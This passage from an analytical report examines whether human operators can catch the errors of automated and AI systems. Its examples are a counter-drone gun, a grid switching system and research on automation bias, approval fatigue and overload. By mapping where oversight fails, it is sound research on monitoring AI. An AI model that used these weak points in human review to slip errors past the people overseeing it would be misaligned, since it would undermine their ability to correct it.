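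| Carrying it out | 0.0001 | Base value, since the crew only has to operate a few switches |

The fifth possible failure, poor coordination between teams, does not apply here because one crew does everything. Together, the steps give a failure probability of about 0.004, one-fifth of the old figure.

Hunter and colleagues then separately calculate the chance that a competent crew runs out of time. They assume that the crew has at least 20 minutes and needs a median of five. If the slowest 5% of crews take at least twice the median, the chance of running out of time is 0.0005, which hardly affects the total. If those crews take at least three times the median, the chance is 0.02, five times the combined probability of all the other failures, which is 0.004. They consider the smaller spread more realistic. They also note a belief that crews could hesitate while trying to restore the backup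 water supply. Counting that hesitation as a decision failure would raise the 0.004 to 0.02.

A single judgement about hesitation, or about how much crews vary in speed, can therefore change the estimate fivefold. Licensed crews practise this task regularly, with a written procedure and instruments that show the water level directly.

### Whether nuclear figures apply to AI

The 0.004 applies to a reactor crew that knows something has happened, because alarms are sounding and the reactor has shut down, and that has a procedure linking each reading to an action. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from it that a dispatcher catches 99.6% of an AI system's bad proposals. A dispatcher looking at a plausible switching sequence has no alarm, and no procedure can list every way the sequence might be wrong. In the NRC's method, a dispatcher's failure to catch a bad proposal is mostly one of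 detection and understanding, and the low base values for those steps assume familiar events and reliable information.

The nuclear figures also cover only failures to act when needed. They don't include how often a crew would open the relief valves for no reason, so they can't be used to estimate *f*. Measured catch rates from people who work with AI are a better source for both numbers, and a trial with the base's own operators would be better still.

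The method's structure transfers more easily than its numbers. The list of steps is a good way to look for the weak point in an approval procedure, and a base can measure the inputs to the time calculation with a stopwatch. Operators can run out of time even when their average response time is well below the time available. Suppose they need a median of eight seconds to identify an object, and have 20 seconds after the gun has detected, labelled and aimed at it. They run out of time in about 1.5% of cases with the smaller of the two spreads above, and in about 8.5% with the larger. If a faster drone leaves them only ten seconds, the figures rise to about 30% and 37%.

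The default determines what happens when time runs out. Suppose the illustrative operator from the start, who catches half the errors and overrides 5% of the correct decisions, runs out of time in 30% of cases. If the gun needs approval, it holds fire in those cases. This spares some light aircraft but lets many more drones through, so oversight now does more good than harm only if firing at an aircraft is at least about 25 times as bad as missing a drone. If the gun fires unless stopped, the required ratio is still 4.9, but the operator prevents 30% less harm.

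In the timed-out cases, nobody has looked at the object, so it is an aircraft 2% of the time and a drone 98% of the time. Holding fire is the better default only if shooting down one aircraft does more harm than letting 49 drones through. In that case, firing at every "drone" label without an operator would also do more harm than good.

### Acceptance, restriction and leaving the gun in its crate

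Restricted employment and acceptance fit into the same comparison. Suppose, again for illustration, that 200 light aircraft and 100 drones come within range of the base each year, and that the classifier mislabels 1% of the aircraft. Blocking the sector that faces the airfield keeps 190 aircraft out of the line of fire, as before, but 20 drones arrive from that side. The operator has the same catch rate of 50% and false override rate of 5%, and delay does no harm. The gun stops every drone it fires at, and without it every drone gets through.

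The table gives the expected harm per year, measured in drones that get through. Each column uses a different value for the harm of firing at a light aircraft, in the same unit.

| Option | Aircraft = 3 drones | Aircraft = 10 | Aircraft = 30 | Aircraft = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | **6** | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| Operator approves each shot | 8 | **15** | 35 | 105 |
| Block the airfield sector | 20 | 21 | **23** | 30 |
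| Block the sector and require approval | 24 | 25 | 26 | **29** |
| Don't use the gun | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A different option is best in each column, so the dispute over which to choose is largely about the value in the column heading. That value isn't a property of the technology, and the supplier can't provide it. In the last column, approval alone is slightly worse than having no gun, because the operator still lets the gun fire at one aircraft a year.

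The blocked sector does well on the right side of the table because it removes 95% of the errors, while operator approval removes half. If the attackers noticed the gap and sent 60 of the 100 drones from the airfield side, the blocked sector's figure in the third column would rise to 63, and approval would be the better option at 35.

The bottom row shows the harm from not using the system, and it needs as much scrutiny as the other rows. It assumes that the base has no other defence. If soldiers with older equipment can stop 70 of the 100 drones, 30 get through without the new gun, which is about as good as the best option for using the gun in the last column. The commander should compare the gun with what the base would otherwise do, although suppliers prefer a comparison with no defence.

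### The counter-drone memorandum of 2026

Waiting for approval also means not using the system. Pete Hegseth signed a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026 and released it on 2 October. Under the memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that its targets include slow radio-frequency authorisations and safety reviews. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. If an approving official hasn't responded within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office.

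Under the memorandum, officials are also to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk, so that operators can use the system while others finish the longer paperwork. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to be the Pentagon's own release, says the armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. It also says that the rules on operational use stay the same and that nobody may compromise public safety. Hegseth has therefore sped up the delivery of counter-drone weapons without removing any requirement that an operator approve a shot.

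He issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. The changes Vincent describes remove references to a deputy general counsel and route completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. The corrected copy keeps the instruction about delay and Hegseth's line that "self-imposed restrictions" will not hold up protection against drones.

In January the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) raised concerns with the secretary of defense and the service secretaries. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, has acknowledged that inspectors found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical installations exposed. ExecutiveGov reports that guidance Hegseth signed in December 2025 had already removed limits that tied defensive action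 strictly to a base's boundaries, so commanders can act across a wider area. If the base is next to an airfield, that wider area may also contain more light aircraft.

Counting delay as a risk is right in principle, as the invented gun shows. Suppose engineers need three months to run a proper trial with operators. With no gun and no other defence, 25 drones get through in that time. If the base uses the gun with the airfield sector blocked, and an aircraft counts as 30 drones, the expected harm over the same three months is equivalent to about six drones getting through. An official who can only approve or refuse the gun has to choose between an unknown amount of harm and 25 drones getting through. An interim approval that requires the airfield sector to be blocked gives the base most of the protection at once, and the trial still takes place.

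The benefit of an interim approval depends on the condition attached to it. Interim approval for unrestricted use would amount to accepting the risk, and an approval that officials renew every few months without new evidence would soon become permanent in practice. The rule against repeated reviews needs similar care, since use at a base beside a civil airfield should count as different from use at a base in the desert.

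The new procedure also puts uneven pressure on officials. Those who refuse must justify their decision to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use, and those who don't answer can expect a call from the secretary's office. Officials who approve still sign for the risk under the ordinary safety rules, but approving too quickly triggers no comparable escalation. Recording a "risk of inaction" would be fairer to both sides if the entry had to include an estimate of how many drones are likely to come, what they would do, and how many the existing defences would stop.

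The drones' purpose matters most at bases inside the United States. Vincent mentions fears that recent incursions over American bases were for surveillance and reconnaissance. A drone that photographs a runway does some harm, but far less than one that drops a grenade on a barracks. If most of the drones carry cameras, firing at a light aircraft could easily be thousands of times as bad as missing a drone, a ratio well beyond the last column of the table. For the same gun at a base under bombardment, the ratio might belong in the first column.

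### The argument that human approval costs lives

Critics of mandatory approval can use the inequality to make a strong case, because machines improve faster than people. If only one "drone" label in 1,000 is wrong and the operator performs as before, the operator spares one aircraft for every 100 drones let through. When those drones carry explosives, the approval step causes more deaths than it prevents. The deaths it causes are easy to miss, because investigators will ask why nobody checked the target when a pilot is killed, but may never find out that an operator hesitated for four seconds before a barracks was bombed. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore demand too much human approval.

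This argument is correct in some conditions. When a ship far from civilian traffic is under missile attack, the error rate is low, there is little time to respond, and failing to stop a missile could do great harm. Navies have long let their close-in guns fire without approval for each shot. A base under a mass drone attack is in a similar position if the civil airspace is closed. Requiring approval for each shot there for the sake of appearances would be hard to justify to the people living on the base.

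The main weakness is the assumption that only one label in 1,000 is wrong. As the section on risk acceptance showed, 300 passes without an error only rule out mislabelling rates above about 1%, and with the traffic assumed here, a 1% rate makes about two labels in 100 wrong. As the share of wrong labels rises from one in 1,000 to two in 100, the required ratio falls from 100 to 4.9. A commander who doesn't know the error rate under local conditions therefore doesn't know whether the operator increases or reduces deaths. The error rate can also rise suddenly. If a flying club buys a type of aircraft that the classifier wasn't trained on, every gun with that classifier is likely to make the same mistake, whereas operators at different bases are less likely to fail together.

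The argument also leaves out the options between requiring approval for every shot and requiring it for none. The base can require approval only when an object is low and head-on, or only while the airfield is open. When ten drones arrive at once, it can let the gun fire unless the operator stops it. Each option gives up some of the operator's protection where keeping it would do the most harm.

The base can also try to lower the false override rate. If a sharper camera and practice on real drones cut it from 5% to 1%, with everything else as in the first example, oversight is worthwhile if firing at an aircraft is at least about as bad as missing a drone. Improving the catch rate helps less, since even an operator who caught every error would only lower the required ratio of harms from 4.9 to about 2.5. Training operators to be suspicious of the machine may improve the catch rate but make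 the false override rate worse. A trial of such training has to include many real drones, because the second effect can't be measured if operators see only the machine's mistakes.

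## Whether people catch the machine's errors

The last section used a hypothetical operator who catches half of the classifier's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct labels. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how well real people catch a machine's errors, at first mostly with students and pilots using automated aids, and more recently with people who work with AI. The results vary widely between tasks, but some of the reasons are fairly clear.

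### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the operator approves a shot at a light aircraft because the classifier labels it a drone. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the classifier labels a drone as a bird and the operator lets it pass, although the camera plainly shows a drone.

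Complacency, which is related to automation bias, means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants. Researchers used to treat the two as separate problems, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. People become complacent when manual tasks compete with watching the machine. This happens to experts too, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

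Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. They studied both when the machine first failed after a long run of correct performance. An operator at the air base would often be in that position, because they see only about two false "drone" labels a year.

An early experiment shows how large both kinds of error can be. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's job. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events in a little over an hour. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions at six others. The experimenters told these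 students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or 41%. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, though the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

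On average, these students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. A sign in the gun's cabin warning that the classifier makes mistakes would therefore probably achieve little, because these students already believed their aid made mistakes and followed it anyway.

The aid still improved the total score, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. On the 88 events where it worked properly, students with the aid got 83 right and students without it got 72. By subtraction, on the twelve where it didn't, students with the aid got five or six right and students without it got nearly all of them. The net benefit depends on counting every event equally. If a mistake on one of those twelve events had done twice as much harm as any other mistake, the students without the aid would have done better overall.

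Skitka considers two explanations for errors of commission. People may stop looking for other evidence once they have the machine's instruction, or they may see the other evidence and discount it. At the base, a better camera picture won't help an operator who doesn't look at it or doesn't believe it.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to remember signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Similarly, an operator who has shot at a light aircraft may sincerely report that it looked like a drone on the camera. Investigators therefore need the camera recording as well as the operator's account.

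### When people and AI do better together

A person working with an AI system can be compared with the person alone or with the system alone. A grid company deciding whether to buy the switching system should compare dispatchers who use it with dispatchers who don't. A base deciding whether to add an operator to the gun should compare the gun and operator together with the gun alone. Dispatchers may do better with the system than without it, even if the decisions they make after reviewing its proposals are worse on average than the proposals themselves.

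The largest review of such comparisons found roughly that pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 separate results. They expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of +0.64. Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse, at −0.23. The second result differs considerably between kinds of experiment:

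| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| AI better than people when each works alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 |

The last two rows are the most useful for oversight. When people were better at a task than the AI system, they also seemed to know when to believe it, and the combination did better than either alone. When they were worse, their involvement reduced accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that doing the task and judging the AI's advice take the same skill, so someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one can't tell good advice from bad either.

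One team ran experiments on two tasks, using the same interface and an AI system that was right 73% of the time in both. In the first task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system. For every 100 reviews, they must have changed at least four of the system's correct answers to wrong ones. If they also corrected nine of its 27 errors, they changed 13 correct answers. In the second task, identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system. They must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the system made, or 63%.

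An operator who is better than the classifier at telling a low, head-on light aircraft from a drone is in the same position as the people judging birds. To find such operators, a base should test them without the classifier, on the kinds of object the classifier gets wrong. Overall accuracy is the wrong standard, because a classifier that beats an operator on clear pictures may still do worse on low, head-on aircraft.

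The negative averages don't prove that an approval step increases harm, because most of these experiments counted every error equally, and firing at an aircraft may be far worse than missing a drone. The averages are also a poor guide to any one system, since the experiments' results differ far more than chance would explain.

More recent AI has not changed the pattern. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step, so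 some details are probably wrong. The close agreement with the earlier review, which covered almost entirely different papers, is still reassuring.

### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

Two survey experiments used the task closest to the gun operator's. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. Participants practised on five pictures and then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After answering, they usually received a suggestion that was randomly right or wrong. The experimenters said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

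How readily people followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

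The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The 16% could reflect good judgment or stubbornness. The results for people who had done poorly in practice are more informative. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the changes were for the better, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The experiment therefore shows how people use advice when they have little judgment of their own to compare it with, and is a poor model of how trained operators would use it.

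A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. It looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%, though the rounds counted appear to include those in which the AI was right. The figures were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians in a statistical model that covered only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

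Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a source described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often civilians changed theirs. This is encouraging for a base that wants its operators to consider test results.

The comparison can't establish that training explains the cadets' results, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% correct during practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The experiment tested only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to miss an event that the AI had failed to report.

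The apparent rate at which both groups rejected correct AI advice, about 45% of rounds, probably overstates the false override rate. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, which is almost the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or about 519). The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would then count as having rejected the advice. The 45% figure is not a reliable estimate of *f* unless those rounds are separated out.

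### Which remedies work

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and that adding a second crew member reduced neither. Training probably helps only with commission because people can learn to check every message, but an omission comes with no message to check. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if training makes wrong approvals rarer without eliminating them. For the gun, training may reduce the number of shots at light aircraft, but the operator may still miss drones labelled as birds.

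In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to answer for their decisions had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may be because feeling responsible makes people careful, or because careful pilots are more likely to say they feel responsible. Either way, a commander probably can't produce the same effect by writing accountability into the operator's job description.

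Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice could plausibly help them catch its errors, because they would have their own judgment to compare with it. The aircraft experiments used this order for everyone, so they can't show how much it helps. But a gun operator who sees the word "drone" before looking at the picture may catch fewer errors than the participants did. Deciding first also takes time. The dispatcher could sketch a switching plan before opening the system's proposal, but that would mean doing much of the work the system was meant to save.

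**Explanations and confidence scores** have been widely studied, with disappointing results. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 update found greater gains over people working alone when the AI system gave explanations, but no comparable advantage over the better of the person or the AI working alone. This result was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

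An explanation can make both good and bad advice more convincing. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make people check the output for themselves, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A label of "94% drone" is therefore less useful to an operator than a measured wingspan beside the camera picture, because the operator can check the wingspan against the picture.

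A presentation hosted by NASA is more hopeful. It argues that people respond worse to failures when a system is highly automated, but that transparency can lessen this effect because people who can see what the automation is doing stay more aware of the situation.

**Dividing the work** may be more promising. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI system gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start. Their average was +0.22, but this is far too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had significantly better results on both comparisons, though this finding was again only exploratory. At the base, the classifier could filter out the birds and the operator could identify everything that might be a drone or an aircraft. Each would then do the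 part it is better at, and the operator would have their own task instead of checking the classifier's work.

Motivation also matters, and hour-long experiments hardly test it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study with eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and they valued being able to share cases with each other, but they still doubted whether their corrections mattered. The study was small and no lives were at stake, so it is weak evidence of how many errors people would catch in a control room. But the tutors' doubts suggest a simple precaution. A grid company could tell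 its dispatchers what happened to each proposal they rejected, including the ones that would have been fine.

### Green's case against oversight rules

If people often fail to catch errors, a policy that requires human oversight may do harm. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the human in the loop instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use. In his view, they also shift responsibility from the officials who bought the system to the employee who uses it.

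The gun's safety file fits this description if it relies on an untested operator to make a doubtful classifier acceptable. If the file had not listed the operator as a safeguard, somebody might have insisted on more testing or a mechanical stop.

The best reply is that Green's evidence counts against oversight that nobody has designed or tested, and that some people do catch errors. The people who identified birds corrected most of the AI system's mistakes, and the cadets followed little of the wrong advice. Even the students in the NASA experiment resisted about a third of the wrong instructions. If the base uses the gun anyway, removing an operator who catches a third of its errors could leave the pilots worse off, depending on how many real drones that operator would have stopped it from shooting. Green's examples also come mostly from public administration, where an agency can often go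 back to deciding cases without the algorithm. A base under drone attack may not have an acceptable alternative.

Rather than propose simply removing the person, Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it. For the gun, that means measuring *d* and *f* before writing either into the safety file. Green and his critics have little to disagree about on this point.

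*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It distinguishes three goals of increasing difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and reaching a better joint result than either human or system could alone. The third requires people to fix wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone, so it is the only goal that accounts for the false override rate. A base that promises error detection should not assume it has also achieved a better joint result.

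They also divide oversight among different people. An operator watches individual shots, engineers look for patterns across many shots, and compliance officers check that everyone follows the rules. This could help with silent errors. The operator will rarely notice a drone labelled as a bird, but an engineer who reviews a month of recordings might find a dozen. A later review can't save an aircraft that the gun has already hit, however. Gaube and colleagues accept, citing Green, that oversight may be humanly impossible in some situations, and they warn that poor design can create an illusion of control.

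*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an older list of conditions that adds to the four premises at the start of this discussion of oversight. In that list, Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. The first two correspond closely to the premises of authority and noticing. The other two concern operators who are exhausted or no longer care, and who can therefore fail even with a perfect display. Neither framework gives the rate at which overseers catch errors, and neither has been shown to raise it.

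### From experiments to trained crews

Trained professionals also miss the machine's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and that the less experienced were more likely to follow the software. However, another study by Mosier's group found that more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Experience may therefore protect people better when the machine gives wrong advice than when it gives none, which would match the result for training, but two professions are too few to be sure.

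Other differences between the laboratory and the control room make real catch rates hard to predict. The students had gauges they knew to be accurate, while a dispatcher who relies on the same incomplete database as the AI system has no such check. But a dispatcher can telephone the repair crew, while participants in the aircraft experiments had to answer within seconds and could not ask anyone. The cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for doing the survey. An operator who could kill a pilot has much stronger reasons to be careful, and perhaps also to hesitate over real drones.

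The machine's error rate probably has the most effect on whether people catch its errors. In the NASA experiment, the aid failed at 12 of 100 events. A good classifier fails far less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who catches most errors in a demanding test may therefore catch fewer after six months in which the machine has rarely failed.

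This means a realistic trial has to be large. The base needs roughly 96 classifier errors to estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If 2% of "drone" labels are wrong, it needs about 4,800 labels, and more if a few operators supply all the data. The quiet base would take nearly half a century to collect that many labels from real traffic, so the trial has to use simulated or recorded objects. The organisers can shorten the trial by making a fifth of the labels wrong, but operators will soon learn to expect errors, and the catch rate will probably be higher than in an ordinary month.

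## Overload: too many alerts, too little time

In the aircraft experiments, participants judged one picture at a time and had nothing else to do. An operator at the air base might face ten objects at once while talking to the airfield by radio, then see nothing but birds for the next six hours. People use the word "overload" for several different problems, and each lets the machine's errors through in its own way:

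| Problem | Counter-drone gun | Grid switching system | Why errors get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many items | Dozens of alerts an hour, mostly about birds | 60 proposals in an hour | Some items get no review, or all get a shorter one |
| Too little time for each | One fast drone, ten seconds away | A line that will fail within a minute | The reviewer has to decide before finding the evidence |
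| Competing tasks | The operator also works the radio | The dispatcher also directs repair crews | The reviewer is looking elsewhere when the error appears |
| Long monitoring with rare events | A night watch at a base with two false labels a year | Months of sound proposals | The reviewer stops looking closely |

The last problem, underload, is nearly the opposite of overload. An operator with too little to do also misses errors, and remedies for the other problems can leave the operator with too little to do. If the base posts a second operator for busy nights, both will have less to do on quiet ones.

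Too little time for a single alert is easier to recognise than the effects of competing tasks or quiet watches. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and SPAR-H multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by ten when time is barely adequate.

### Competing tasks and quiet watches

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to spot any it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others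 at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

When people had only the monitoring to do, they caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. A base that tests its operators with no radio to answer may therefore overestimate the share of failures they will catch on duty.

People who supervise AI agents nearly always have a competing task, because they are using the agent to get something done. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same person must pursue their own goal, grant permissions, check the agent's accuracy and foresee the consequences of each step. They call the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each permission request also interrupts the person's work, which gives them a reason to answer quickly.

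The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a dial and reporting its occasional double jumps. Researchers have since observed the same loss of attention in industrial process control, semi-automated trains and the detection of computer intrusions. People who only monitored in the flight simulator did well, but their sessions ended after 30 minutes, about when Mackworth's volunteers began to get worse.

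People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even in a short session. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The same group later attributed much of the increase to people becoming more willing to answer "nothing there", which also reduced false alarms.

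This complicates the case against an operator at a quiet base. Suppose 2% of the "drone" labels are wrong, and a long run of correct labels reduces the share of wrong labels the operator catches from 50% to 20%, but also reduces the share of correct labels they override from 5% to 1%. Requiring the operator's approval is then worthwhile if firing at an aircraft is at least 2.5 times as bad as missing a drone, compared with 4.9 times before. The threshold falls because mistaken overrides drop by a larger proportion than catches do. Only a long trial could show whether both rates fall together at the base.

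### How many drones one person can supervise

Armed forces would like one person to supervise several drones, and engineers have a formula for how many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back up to standard. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots one person can operate at once. In its usual form, the formula is:

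fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. While the operator deals with one drone, the other three fly by themselves, and the operator returns to each just as its 60 seconds run out.

That schedule keeps the operator busy for the whole 80-second cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep this operator busy 75% of the time and two would do so 50% of the time, so by that standard the operator should control no more than two.

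Cummings and Mitchell also add a drone's waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If this operator takes an average of 40 seconds to notice a problem, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ (20 + 40) + 1 = 2.

In a simulation built to measure the effect of waiting, one person supervised four drones attacking air-defence targets on a schedule. The drones followed planned routes, while the operator changed the plan after unexpected events and sometimes armed and fired the weapons. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. Even for highly automated drones that needed the operator only in exceptional cases, the prediction fell by 36%.

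These percentages are changes in a model's prediction, because every operator in the simulation had four drones. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many drones a person can control, not an exact number. Estimates from earlier simulations ranged from one to twelve aircraft, depending partly on how autonomous the aircraft were. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) offer another version that they describe as more accurate than earlier ones.

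Fan-out has a more serious limitation as a measure of oversight. It depends on how often drones need help, but a drone that has chosen the wrong target with high confidence doesn't appear to need any. If a supplier makes the drones request help less often, their neglect time and fan-out rise, even if their decisions are no better. A commander who then gives each operator eight drones instead of four halves the time available to check each drone for such mistakes.

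### When proposals arrive faster than people can review them

In the grid control room, the same problem appears as a queue of proposals waiting for review. Suppose that during a storm the AI system makes 60 switching proposals an hour, and a dispatcher needs 90 seconds to review each one properly. Each hour's proposals would then take one dispatcher 90 minutes to review.

The dispatcher finishes 40 of the 60 proposals in the first hour. After four hours, 80 are waiting, which is two hours' work, and the conditions they were meant for may no longer exist. The dispatcher can prevent the backlog by spending only 60 seconds on each proposal, but has to skip something to do so, perhaps the call to the repair crew. Managers might mistake this for an improvement because no proposals are waiting.

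The company could instead let proposals take effect if nobody reviews them in time. If the dispatcher catches half of the errors in the 40 proposals they review, and the other 20 take effect unreviewed, they catch a third of all errors. If unreviewed proposals expire, none of the bad ones among those 20 take effect, but a third of all the good proposals are lost too.

Having slightly less than an hour's work per hour isn't enough, because proposals don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and review times that vary a lot, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. For one dispatcher and 90-second reviews, this gives:

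| Proposals per hour | Time the dispatcher is busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 28 | 70% | 3.5 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |

The real waits in a storm would probably be longer, because one falling tree can overload several lines at once, so proposals come in bursts. An average over the whole month would not show these longer waits.

### Alarm limits and Milford Haven

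Process plants have dealt with too many alerts for decades. One of the best-known cases is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to the British Health and Safety Executive's summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The screens didn't give them the overview of the process they needed, and the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but wouldn't have corrected the false valve reading.

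The most widely used limits on alarms come from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), whose guide is now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), and from the American standard ISA-18.2. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the limits from EEMUA's 1999 edition and compares them with ISA's:

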